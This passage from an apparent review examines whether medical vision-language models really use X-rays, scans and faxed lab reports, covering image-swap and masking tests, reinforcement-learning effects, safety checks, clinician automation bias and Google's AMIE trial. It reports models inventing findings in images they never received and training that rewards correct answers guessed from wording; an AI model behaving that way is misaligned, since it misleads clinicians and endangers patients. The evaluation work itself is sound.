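Lotfinia and colleagues also cite an Italian study in which blank pictures lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27.9 percentage points and that of three other models by 2.4 to 8.5 points. GPT-4o may have used the pictures more than the other models did, or it may have refused to answer more often, as it did in the Microsoft tests.

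In a more demanding test, the Microsoft team replaced the picture in some quiz questions with one that supported an originally wrong option, so a model using the picture should change its answer to that option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. The team treated these drops as failures, so they evidently counted the newly supported option as correct.

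On that reading, GPT-5 still chose the option that matched the new picture about half the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that it used many of the pictures. The drop of nearly 32 points may have occurred because GPT-5 remembered some original answers, the text fitted the original disease better, or the new picture was a less typical example. The test shows that the original score overstated how well GPT-5 could read pictures, but it does not show by how much.

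### Hiding the finding

If a model reports an effusion because of a shadow at the bottom of the film, covering the shadow should change its answer. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on the 452 films where a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. They blacked out the box and counted how many of each system's correct answers changed.

Any black rectangle might change a model's answer, so they also covered an area of the same size away from the box, first in the corner farthest from it and then in a comparable part of the chest, usually the same place on the other side. The table includes RAD-DINO, an image classifier that receives the film but no text.

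| System | Changed when box hidden | Changed when corner hidden | Changed when comparable area hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Hiding the finding changed more answers than hiding another area did, so all four systems used the marked area to some extent. For Qwen, the difference between hiding the finding and hiding a comparable area was only four percentage points.

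A model can use the film and still give the same answer when the box is hidden. RAD-DINO receives no text and was the most accurate system on the questions about findings, yet hiding the box changed few of its answers. It probably used evidence elsewhere on the film. Some findings appear in both lungs, and 176 of the 452 cases came from films with more than one box for the same finding, of which the researchers hid only one. The boxes also didn't always mark the right place. Two radiologists checked a sample of 120, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did.

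Radiologists also differ in how much they depend on the marked area. On 100 of these films, hiding it changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of another's. The three vision-language models in the table were in between, at 20.5% to 27.7%. No fixed percentage can therefore be used to determine whether a reader is using the film properly.

The type of film may matter too. Hiding the box changed 72.1% of Gemma's correct answers on standard back-to-front films but 21.0% on front-to-back films, which hospitals mostly take with portable machines when patients are too ill to move. The two groups of films had different mixes of findings, so illness may not be the reason for the difference.

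A doctor can't use a model's high confidence as a sign that it found its evidence in the right place. Qwen's confidence averaged 82.3% on correct answers that changed when the researchers hid the marked area and 93.5% on those that didn't. One possible reason is that a film with several signs of disease makes a model more confident and also leaves evidence in view when one area is hidden.

### Swapping in another patient's film

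A film from another patient looks more natural than a film with a black rectangle. Lotfinia and colleagues made two swaps for each question about a finding. In the same-label swap, the new film matched the original on whether the finding was present, so the right answer stayed the same. The opposite-label swap changed the right answer.

They considered only questions that a system had answered correctly with the original film, and calculated three measures:

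- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of those answers that stayed the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that changed after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), the extra changes that occurred when the right answer changed.

Qwen kept 74.3% of its correct answers after the same-label swap, so it changed 25.7% even though the label stayed the same. After the opposite-label swap, it changed 48.4%. Its premium is the difference, 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 percentage points.

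| System | Input | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Film only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Film and question | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Film and question | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Film and question | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Film and question | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | Film and question | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B, text-only | Question only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
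| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Question only | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma's premium differs slightly from the formula because it covers only questions that Gemma answered after both swaps.

LLaVA-Med received the films, but every answer it gave was yes, so its results match those of the two text-only systems. Mistral changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the finding appeared or disappeared, and almost as many, 13.6%, when the right answer stayed the same, so its changes had little to do with the finding. Without the same-label swap, the 15.0% could be mistaken for modest use of the film.

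The four systems at the top of the table kept about half of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap. This result can come from a model that ignores the film half the time or from one that uses every film but reads it badly.

Suppose a model answers from the film alone. It says yes to 90% of films that show an effusion, but says no to only 40% of films that don't. With 100 films of each kind, it gets 90 + 40 = 130 right. The researchers then replace the film in each of those 130 cases:

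- After the same-label swap, it says yes again in 90% of the 90 cases and no again in 40% of the 40 cases. It keeps 81 + 16 = 97 answers, for a UAR of 74.6%.
- After the opposite-label swap, it changes to no in 40% of the 90 cases and to yes in 90% of the 40 cases. It changes 36 + 36 = 72 answers, for an OFR of 55.4%.

This model repeats 44.6% of its initially correct answers after the finding appears or disappears, although it always uses the film. Its premium is 30 points, close to those of Gemma and MedGemma, and equals its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 100 (90 + 40 − 100). A premium clearly above zero therefore shows that the answers depend on the films, but a low one can occur because the model ignores the films or because it misreads them.

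The answers may also depend on other differences between films that show a disease and healthy ones, such as tubes, wires and the type of machine. When the researchers used only replacement films taken from the same direction as the original, the premiums of the four systems ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 instead of 22.7 to 41.8. Some of the apparent skill may therefore have come from recognizing the type of film.

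The averages hide large differences between findings. After the opposite-label swap, these four systems changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7% of their correct answers about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). A hospital that relied on the average could easily miss that a model gave nearly the same answer about atelectasis for every film.

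The researchers repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays. The same four systems used the X-rays, and Mistral again changed its answers without following the finding. Qwen's OFR was 49.6%. The study did not include the large commercial models, but outsiders could run the same swaps on them because the test requires only the models' answers.

### Comparing models with radiologists

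Lotfinia and colleagues also asked two radiologists the same questions about 200 films, half of which showed the finding in question. The radiologists got 86.0% and 82.0% right, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. If the radiologists read swapped films equally well, their premiums would be about 72 and 64 points, far above any in the table.

The systems that used the films found about as many of the real findings as the radiologists did, but they also reported the finding on 40% to 49% of the films without it, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists.

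On a second set of 80 films, the result reversed, and both models outscored all three radiologists. The radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, the text-only MedGemma scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. All 80 films showed the finding, so always answering yes gave a perfect score. A claim that a model outperforms radiologists means little unless the test includes enough films without the finding.

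The films in these tests were 224 by 224 pixels, a quarter of the width that MedGemma normally uses. The radiologists read the same small images, so the comparison is fair, but both the radiologists and the models might get different scores on full-size films.

### Whether training for accuracy weakens image use

Developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards answers that meet some standard. If the standard is a correct final answer, the model gets the same reward whether it used the image or guessed from the wording.

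*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an older open model, on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. The versions were the original, one trained further with reinforcement learning on medical text, and one trained further with reinforcement learning on medical images with questions. Training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%. But the share of answers that changed when the researchers substituted a different image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

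Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the trained model ignored the image in the 60.2% of its answers that stayed the same, because two images can have the same right answer. More than half of the fall in changed answers, from 48.2% to 39.8%, also came from questions that the model had answered wrongly with the real image. The share of questions on which the substitution turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell only from 26.8% to 23.2%, a difference of about 14 questions. The study had no same-label swap, so we can't tell how many of the original model's changes were as arbitrary as Mistral's.

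On the tissue slides of PathVQA, the version trained on text did better with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). With 100 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

The written explanations were also unreliable. *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, the researchers' Cohere Labs Community article, describes a test in which they replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The version trained with images declined to give a definite answer. The version trained on text noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still reported that the liver was normal.

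*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), from a larger group in the same project, added a test without any image. The table gives the paper's results on the same four benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Real image | Gray image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
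| Reinforcement learning with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

Compared with a gray image, the real image added almost the same amount to both versions' scores, 12.5 percentage points for the version trained with images and 13 for the original. Only the comparison with no image, where the real image added four points for the trained version and 22 for the original, suggests that training severely reduced image use. Without an image, the original scored 34.5%, which is probably below what guessing would score on these questions, so it may often have failed to give an answer. The training may mainly have taught the model to answer even without an image.

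This second paper also reports that neither kind of reinforcement learning produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy or image use over the original model. Together, the two papers show that accuracy can rise slightly without image use improving. They are only weak evidence that the training made image use worse.

Both papers report the same accuracy for "shuffled" images, but *Beyond Accuracy* describes these as other images from the benchmark, and the later paper as the original image cut into squares and rearranged. A changed answer would mean something different in each case.

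CORAL, the last version in the table, is the group's attempt at a better reward. The model gets one point for a right answer and another half point if its answer changes when the training program swaps in a similar image that has a different right answer. Accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points over the original. However, CORAL gave the same answer to real and shuffled images 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original, although the reward was meant to lower that rate. Three of the four test benchmarks had also supplied training images, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from familiarity.

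An answer shouldn't always change when the image does. *SIVA-RL* (2026), which describes another training method, reports that masks, swapped patches and black images each changed the outcome on some questions and not on others. The type of alteration is therefore not enough to determine whether training should reward a changed answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a method that instead rewards the model for examining parts of an image that support the answer or guide where it looks next.

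### Changing one value on a lab report

The same approach works for documents, in some ways better, because a researcher can change one digit on a lab report and know exactly what the new answer should be. It is hard to remove an effusion from a real radiograph without altering anything else.

In the spironolactone example, the faxed potassium is 5.9, and the guideline table allows 25 mg a day up to 5.0. A hospital could test its software with edited copies of the fax:

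| Edit | Potassium the model should report | Advice it should give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | Do not start |
| Potassium changed to 6.1 | 6.1 | Do not start |
| Potassium changed to 4.9 | 4.9 | 25 mg a day |
| Sodium changed, potassium left alone | 5.9 | Do not start |
| Black bar over the potassium | None, because it can't be read | Check the value first |

The edits to 6.1 and 4.9 work like the same-label and opposite-label swaps. A model that always advised against the drug would pass with 6.1 and fail with 4.9. Asking for the value as well as the advice shows where an error began. If the model reports 4.9 but still advises against the drug, it read the fax correctly and made its mistake with the guideline or in its reasoning. The sodium edit tests whether irrelevant changes affect the answer, and the black bar tests whether the model invents a number.

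The tester has to change everything on the page that depends on the value. Many lab reports print an "H" beside a high result, and leaving it next to 4.9 would create a contradiction. If the file is a PDF with a hidden text layer, the tester has to change the value there too. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the tester should submit the unedited page several times to measure how often that happens.

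Some results suggest that models depend more on images of charts and print than on medical images. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues described earlier, a small model got far more digits in documents right with the page than without it. Zafar and colleagues replaced images with similar ones that had a different right answer. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general benchmarks, which included questions about charts. The models had less accuracy to lose on the medical questions, which may explain part of the gap. Replacing a whole chart is also a cruder test than changing one number, because a model could respond to the new chart and still misread a digit.

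Editing the page can also show whether the model misread a value or copied it from the text. In the earlier example, the model returned 3.9 for the faxed 5.9, which matched an old result in the typed summary. If the tester changes the value on the fax to 4.7 and the model still returns 3.9, copying is much more likely, and the tester can confirm it by changing the number in the summary.

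## Checks that catch image errors before a decision

Swapping images in a test shows how much a model relies on them in general, but not whether a particular answer about a patient is right. To catch wrong answers, a clinic needs checks that run on every request before anyone acts on the result. Most of the evidence for such checks comes from benchmarks and simulations.

| Stage | Check | Where the evidence comes from |
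|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Image present, complete and from the right patient | Ordinary software practice |
| Before reading | Image readable and relevant to the question | Benchmarks |
| During reading | Two transcriptions compared | Arithmetic and benchmark error rates |
| During reading | Hard-to-read text sent to a second model | Daily hospital use, without published error rates |
| After reading | Rules on ranges, units and sources | Hospital software for typed data, and a simulation |
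| After reading | Declining to answer | Benchmarks |
| After reading | Answers compared with and without the image | Benchmarks |
| After reading | Review by a clinician | Experiments with radiologists and other reviewers |

### Missing, irrelevant and misfiled images

The easiest check is to count the images. In the earlier example, an ECG photo failed to upload, but the message still listed one attached image. Ordinary software can compare the number of images listed with the number uploaded and stop the request if they differ. This is safer than relying on the model to detect a missing image, because Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning an attachment made models more likely to describe an image they had never received. For a long PDF, the clinic can convert the pages to images itself and count those too.

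Software can also compare the name, date of birth and record number on an image with the patient's chart. For a radiograph, it has to do this before the image reaches the model, because these identifiers are in the file's metadata, which Claude and OpenAI's models don't receive. For a fax, a program has to read the identifiers from the page and may misread them. Requiring two or three identifiers to match makes it less likely that one wrong digit will put a result in another patient's record, but staff have to review more faxes by hand.

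A more elaborate check tests whether the picture fits the question. Miah and colleagues pass the picture and the question through a separate image encoder and measure how similar each patch of the picture is to the question. If the picture shows what the question is about, some patches should become more similar to the question in the encoder's later layers. Their full system also tests for blank images and asks the vision-language model to classify the picture. The system added about 0.17 seconds to a request that took 2.7 seconds, and it works with commercial models because it doesn't need their weights.

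The best version accepted a blank or unrelated image in 6.4% of the question-image pairs in the test. Three-quarters of the pairs had such an image, so it missed about 8.5% of them. It misclassified another 5.2% of the pairs, either by rejecting a valid image or by confusing a blank image with an unrelated one. Only a quarter of the pairs had a valid image, so it may have rejected up to about a fifth of the valid images.

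This could be a serious problem in a clinic, where nearly all images are valid. If 100 of 10,000 requests had an unsuitable image, the check would stop about 91 of them, but it could also stop as many as 2,060 valid requests.

The check is also weakest on images of the right type with the wrong content. If the question is whether a chest film shows an effusion, another patient's chest film fits the question as well as the correct one does, and only the identifiers can reveal the mistake.

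### Images too poor to read

An image can come from the right patient and still be too blurred or noisy to use. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested six models on brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They used 200 images of each type, half of them normal. They altered the images with noise, motion blur, uneven brightness, rotation or cropping, at a weak level that left the image readable or a strong level meant to make it unreadable.

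| Image type | Accuracy on original images | Relative fall with weak distortion | Strongly distorted images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | 9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | 10.5% | 11.5% |

The falls look small partly because the models' accuracy was already low. On chest X-rays, a relative fall of 10.5% takes average accuracy from 60.4% to about 54%, and guessing would score 50%. The researchers also counted refusals as wrong, which lowers some of the scores.

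On average, the models rarely warned that an image was unreadable, but the rate varied widely by model and type of distortion. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise and none with strong rotation. A rotated scan is still readable once someone turns it, so not all of these missing warnings are failures. On MRI scans with strong motion blur, the same version flagged 82.5%, its October upgrade 62.9% and GPT-4o 23.0%. A clinic that relies on a model's warnings should therefore test them again after every update.

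The required answer format also strongly affected how often the model flagged distorted images. On one group of distorted MRI scans, the October version of Claude flagged 62.9% when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when it had to answer with only a category such as "diseased" or "normal". Software that needs a fixed format could add a third option, "can't assess".

The researchers also used real photographs of the retina from Chinese hospitals. MedGemma flagged 78% of the ungradable ones, more than any other model. But on poor photographs that doctors could still grade, its specificity was 77.5% lower than on good ones, so it called many healthy eyes diseased. A model that recognizes unusable images can still misread mediocre ones. The researchers suggest checking image quality separately before diagnosis. Most of the models they tested are from 2024, and current ones may do better.

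### Reading a page twice

A second transcription can catch a misread digit that looks plausible. Two programs read the page separately, software compares the results field by field, and a person checks any field where the results differ. The comparison misses an error only if both programs make the same one.

Suppose each program gets 2% of fields wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% × 2% = 0.04% of fields. If they give the same wrong value in a tenth of those cases, 0.004% of fields pass with an error. But if the programs share half their errors, making the same mistake on the same field, 1% of fields pass with an error.

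Michigan Medicine receives about 2,000 faxes a day. If each had 20 fields, the daily totals for 40,000 fields would be:

| Readers | Wrong values that pass | Fields sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 800 | 0 |
| Two programs, independent errors | 1.6 | about 1,580 |
| Two programs, half of errors shared | about 400 | about 800 |

The programs with shared errors let through 250 times as many wrong values, but staff might think they are more reliable because they disagree half as often. To measure shared errors, a hospital needs a sample of pages with known correct values, so it can count how often both programs give the same wrong value.

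Running the same model twice would probably help least, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes. Two different vision-language models may also replace an unfamiliar drug name with the same common one. A conventional OCR program and a vision-language model should make fewer of the same errors, though a crease that makes a 5 look like a 3 could cause both to misread the digit.

Comparing the output of two programs creates more work for staff if one program is much weaker. In the Indian ultrasound study, the OCR program docTR reproduced 88.4% of numbers exactly and Qwen 2.5 VL reproduced 95.0%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 16% of numbers, and a person would have to check those.

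### Sending hard-to-read text to a second model

Michigan Medicine uses a cheaper arrangement. Rapid OCR, a program that runs on ordinary processors, reads every fax and gives a confidence score for the text it extracts. Only low-scoring sections, such as handwriting or bad scans, go to a vision-language model. The hospital plans to expand the system to 10,000 faxes a day. It reports significantly better data quality but no error rates.

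This saves computing time, but most of the page gets no second reading. If Rapid OCR reads 5.9 as 3.9 with high confidence, no other program checks it. Suppose Rapid OCR misreads 3% of fields and gives two-thirds of those low scores. The other third, 1% of all fields, would enter the record with the wrong value.

The second model may also turn obviously garbled text into a real but wrong drug name. Drug name and dose fields with low scores could therefore go to a person as well as to the second model.

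### Citations, ranges and units

When a system cites the page and region a value came from, a clerk can check the value in seconds. Models are poor at giving the region themselves, as the test on cancer referral forms showed, but OCR programs commonly record where each word is, so software can find the value in the OCR output and display that part of the page. This lookup fails if the OCR program misread the value, and may show the wrong place if the same number appears twice. For guidelines, a system that retrieves pages as images can show the whole page.

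A range check rejects impossible values. It would catch a potassium of 59 but not a 5.9 misread as 3.9, because 3.9 is a possible value. Comparing a new value with earlier ones catches some plausible errors, such as a bisoprolol dose that jumps from 2.5 mg to 7.5 mg. But if the patient's previous potassium was 3.9, this comparison would make the misread 3.9 look more trustworthy than the true 5.9.

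Unit checks work best when the software has a list of the units used for each drug. Doctors prescribe levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in micrograms, so a rule can reject 50 mg without any information about the patient.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fixed rules help when AI agents write in a patient's record. In a simulation at the Charité hospital in Berlin, six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, completed tasks such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Many cases included a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. Before an agent could save anything, 11 rules checked its work, including whether its sources existed and were current. In another version, a second language model also compared each entry with the records.

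| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic system checks only | 19.4% |
| With fixed rules | 16.7% |
| With fixed rules and a second model | 13.2% |

The improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance. The further improvement from the second model was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of the serious errors remained with both safeguards.

In one case, a CT scan unexpectedly showed a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody documented telling the patient's doctors. An agent recorded this correctly but also listed a pleural effusion from the previous day's X-ray as a finding already communicated. A reader might have concluded that the doctors knew about the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination, and the agent corrected it.

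Between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would have done no harm. These unnecessary blocks were a small burden in the simulation, because the agents revised their entries themselves and completed their tasks about as often as before. The burden would be far greater if a nurse had to review every block.

The study also shows that a citation can be accurate and still support a false statement. When a case included a misleading document, the agents opened it in 83% of attempts, whether or not they went on to make an error, and 58% of the false statements cited it.

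All the documents in the simulation were text. If the record had contained a misread potassium value from a lab report, both the rules and the second model would have checked the agent's work against that wrong value.

### Checking a report against a second reading of the film

To catch an invented effusion, a system needs another source of information about the image. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) uses a separate image classifier that scores a film for nine findings. Its checker, RAD-LINTER, is a small language model trained to compare those scores with the written report. If the classifier gives a low score for effusion and the report describes one, RAD-LINTER flags it for review.

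The researchers paired each report with one matching and one mismatched set of scores, so a checker that used only the report or only the scores could get just half the answers right. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and negations. On a second set, which included reports that were harder to label, RAD-LINTER scored 93.4% and the keyword program 75.3%.

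These percentages measure how often RAD-LINTER detects a disagreement between the classifier and the report, not how often it finds a real error in the report. If the classifier misses an effusion, RAD-LINTER will flag a report that correctly mentions it. The method can also miss errors that the classifier and the report share. It runs on a single consumer graphics card, so the main resource it needs is a clinician's time to review the flags. Voting among several vision-language models is another option, but in the HalluCXR tests the strict voting rules missed more than half of the real findings.

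### When a model should decline to answer

A model can avoid some errors by abstaining, or declining to answer, when it is likely to be wrong, but those cases are hard to identify. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals for identifying them, using questions about text in images such as documents, charts and street scenes. A decision counted as right if the model answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong.

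For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words led to the right decision 66.9% of the time. Generating five answers and measuring their agreement did so 64.6% of the time and took five times as much computation. Prompting the model to rate its own confidence did so 60.4% of the time.

The researchers did better by training small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside the network. The best version improved these decisions by 7.6% over the best alternative. The most useful signals came from the middle layers, which suggests that the network contains information about its uncertainty that doesn't appear in its final answer. A hospital can't use this method with most commercial models because it requires access to the models' internal states.

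Another approach is to train the model itself to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* pairs each training question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field, and trains the model to answer only when it has the right image. As described earlier, this greatly reduced mirages, but the model also refused some valid images. The share it refused ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. A hospital would therefore have to test the particular model it plans to use, because results from another run could be misleading.

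### Comparing the answer with and without the image

A system can also test for a mirage while answering a real question. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), a Stanford system that reads ECGs, heart ultrasound and heart MRI scans, does this in three steps:

1. It rephrases the question three times and compares the answers.
2. It sends the question without the image. If the model gives a similarly confident answer, the system flags a possible mirage.
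3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the rephrased answers agree and how much the answer changes without the image. If the score is low, the system refuses to answer or adds a warning.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asadi and colleagues, from the same group, report that the check preserved diagnostic accuracy and that the models inside MARCUS produce mirages when used alone.

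The project's *MARCUS Evaluation Framework* describes the zero as achieved "by design". It counts an answer as a mirage only if the model reports a finding that isn't there and also reports it without the image. MARCUS suppresses answers that stay similar without the image, so it removes exactly the answers that this definition would count. The zero shows that the filter works as intended, but not how often MARCUS misreads a real image or invents a finding only when it has an image.

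The filter can also suppress correct answers. Suppose the woman with a potassium of 5.9 does have tall, pointed T waves on her ECG. A model that reads the tracing correctly may give the same answer without it, because the potassium value in the text already suggests those waves. The filter might then withhold a correct and urgent warning. Models also answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images, so a strict filter could remove many correct answers.

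The comparison works less well with a model that refuses whenever an image is missing. Its answer with an image will always differ from a refusal, even if it copied an effusion from the typed summary. A better test would be to replace the film with one from another patient that shows no effusion. If the model still reports the effusion, the finding probably came from the text. With either test, the clinic pays for several model calls per question, at least four for MARCUS.

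### Clinicians as the last check

Most systems rely on a clinician to catch the errors that remain. But people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

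| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a model misread 5% of images and clinicians corrected its mistakes at these rates, about 4% of the final readings would still be wrong with inexperienced readers and 2.7% with very experienced ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because the radiologists got about one in five ratings wrong even when the suggestion was right, so wrong suggestions didn't cause all of their errors.

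Labeling advice as AI-generated may not help. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. In another study, wrong prompts from older detection software made readers miss cancers that they had found without it. This suggests that clinicians should record their own reading before they see the model's, although this would lose much of the time the model might save.

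Experience also seems to help readers catch errors in written reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), both senior radiologists and residents rated AI-written reports lower than the originals, and the gap was larger among the seniors. The seniors may have noticed more errors, but the study did not count the errors each group caught.

Reviewers can also miss problems when they have no image to interpret. In a Stanford study of language models on cardiac surgery tasks, Leon found that the most common failure in how people worked with the models was accepting a flawed answer on first review. On the most important criteria, reviewers changed 10.16% of their second-round ratings from favorable to unfavorable.

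A clinician who reviews answers after software checks have run will probably catch a smaller share of errors than these studies suggest. Range checks remove absurd values and leave plausible errors, which are the hardest to notice. Automation bias also tends to grow as an answer becomes harder to verify, so how a system presents its answer matters. A doctor who receives only "potassium 3.9" has to open the fax to check it. If the system also shows the creased digit from the fax beside the number, she can see at once that it might be a 5.

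## Trials with clinicians and patients

Benchmarks give a model an image and a question about it. In a consultation, someone first has to realize that an image would help, ask for it, and notice if the photo is too dark to use. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, tested whether a vision-language model could do all three. They used AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In this version, patients could send skin photographs, ECG tracings and clinical documents during a typed chat.

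### How AMIE requests and reads an image

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model that Google had not trained further for the task. Software around the model guided each consultation through history taking, diagnosis and treatment advice, and the patient's remaining questions:

1. During the history, AMIE keeps a profile of the patient, a list of what it still doesn't know, and a list of possible diagnoses that the patient doesn't see.
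2. It repeatedly checks whether it has enough information. If not, it asks about one of the gaps or requests an image. A patient who mentions a rash is asked for photos, and AMIE may then ask for another angle, better lighting or an older picture.
3. When an image arrives, the model has to describe it. For skin, this means the shape, color and distribution of the marks. For an ECG, it means the heart rate, the rhythm, and the main waves and intervals.
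4. It updates the profile and the diagnoses, asks more questions to test the leading ones, and explains them to the patient with reference to the image.
5. After the chat, it writes a ranked list of diagnoses, a management plan and a list of the important image findings.

A doctor can compare the written description with the image, but the description doesn't prove that the model used the image, since models can also describe images they never received. Saab and colleagues warn that the fixed phases may be too rigid if a patient mentions an allergy after AMIE has presented its plan.

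### AMIE against primary care physicians

Organizations that run practical medical exams in Canada and India developed 105 scenarios for the study. For each scenario, the same actor had two typed chats, one with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Nineteen physicians took part. The number of actors is 25 in the paper's summary but 20 in its methods. Eighteen specialists rated the 210 chats, with three assigned to each.

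The skin photos and ECGs came from public collections, and the exam organizations made up the documents. In half of the ECG and document scenarios, the actor sent a smartphone photo of a computer screen instead of a clean file. The researchers chose skin photos and ECGs that were hard to classify and added matching histories, so that neither the image nor the history alone should be enough for a confident diagnosis.

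AMIE did better than the physicians on 7 of 9 measures of image handling and on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy. The specialists judged that AMIE interpreted the images more accurately than the physicians did. They found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the physicians reported findings that an image didn't show.

AMIE and the physicians were both most accurate in the scenarios with documents. AMIE's lead in diagnostic accuracy was statistically significant only in those scenarios. For skin photos and ECGs, the difference could have been due to chance, perhaps because each group was small. The clearest evidence that AMIE diagnoses better than physicians therefore comes from images that contain mainly text.

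When specialists rated the images as poor, diagnostic accuracy fell for both AMIE and the physicians, but significantly less for AMIE. Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE copes better with poor images. It may also have relied more on the history, so a blurred photo would matter less. Invented findings likewise reduced AMIE's accuracy less than the physicians'. AMIE may have recovered from its mistakes, or its diagnosis may not have depended on the image.

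A text-only control would help separate these explanations. In automated tests, diagnosis was more accurate from images and conversation together than from images alone, but the researchers didn't report results for the conversation alone. They point out that diagnoses were more accurate in chats where specialists thought the image had been used appropriately, but an easy case could make both a correct diagnosis and appropriate use of the image more likely.

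Some of AMIE's advantage probably came from describing images explicitly. In one published example, a patient sent photos of an arm. AMIE summarized them and connected them to the patient's earlier answers, while the physician used them without commenting on them directly. One of the nine measures was whether the doctor acknowledged and referred to the image, so a physician who silently reached the right conclusion could lose credit. Patients may well prefer AMIE's approach, because it confirms that the photo arrived and that the doctor is looking at the right spot.

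The physicians were also unaccustomed to consulting by chat, since doctors usually see or at least hear their patients. The specialists weren't told who had written each chat, but AMIE's style may have revealed which ones it wrote. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and all the researchers were current or former employees.

### AMIE's results on each kind of image

The human trial's results by image type appear mainly in graphs, but the automated tests have exact figures. In these tests, a language model played the patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model inside AMIE, graded the conversations. The second column gives results for the same model with medical instructions but without the software that guides the consultation.

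| Image | First diagnosis right, model alone | First diagnosis right, AMIE | Right diagnosis in AMIE's top ten | AMIE conversations with invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 89% | 98% | 98% | 4% |
| Skin photos, PAD-UFES-20 collection | 75% | 84% | 90% | 0% |
| Skin photos, SCIN collection | 49% | 54% | 74% | 1% |
| ECGs | 20% | 28% | 61% | 1% |

AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in nearly three-quarters of the ECG cases, even with the patient's history. The task was hard because the model had to name a specific heart condition without a list of options, but the result is consistent with other general models' poor ECG readings. Matching a primary care physician on ECGs does not make AMIE a good substitute for a cardiologist.

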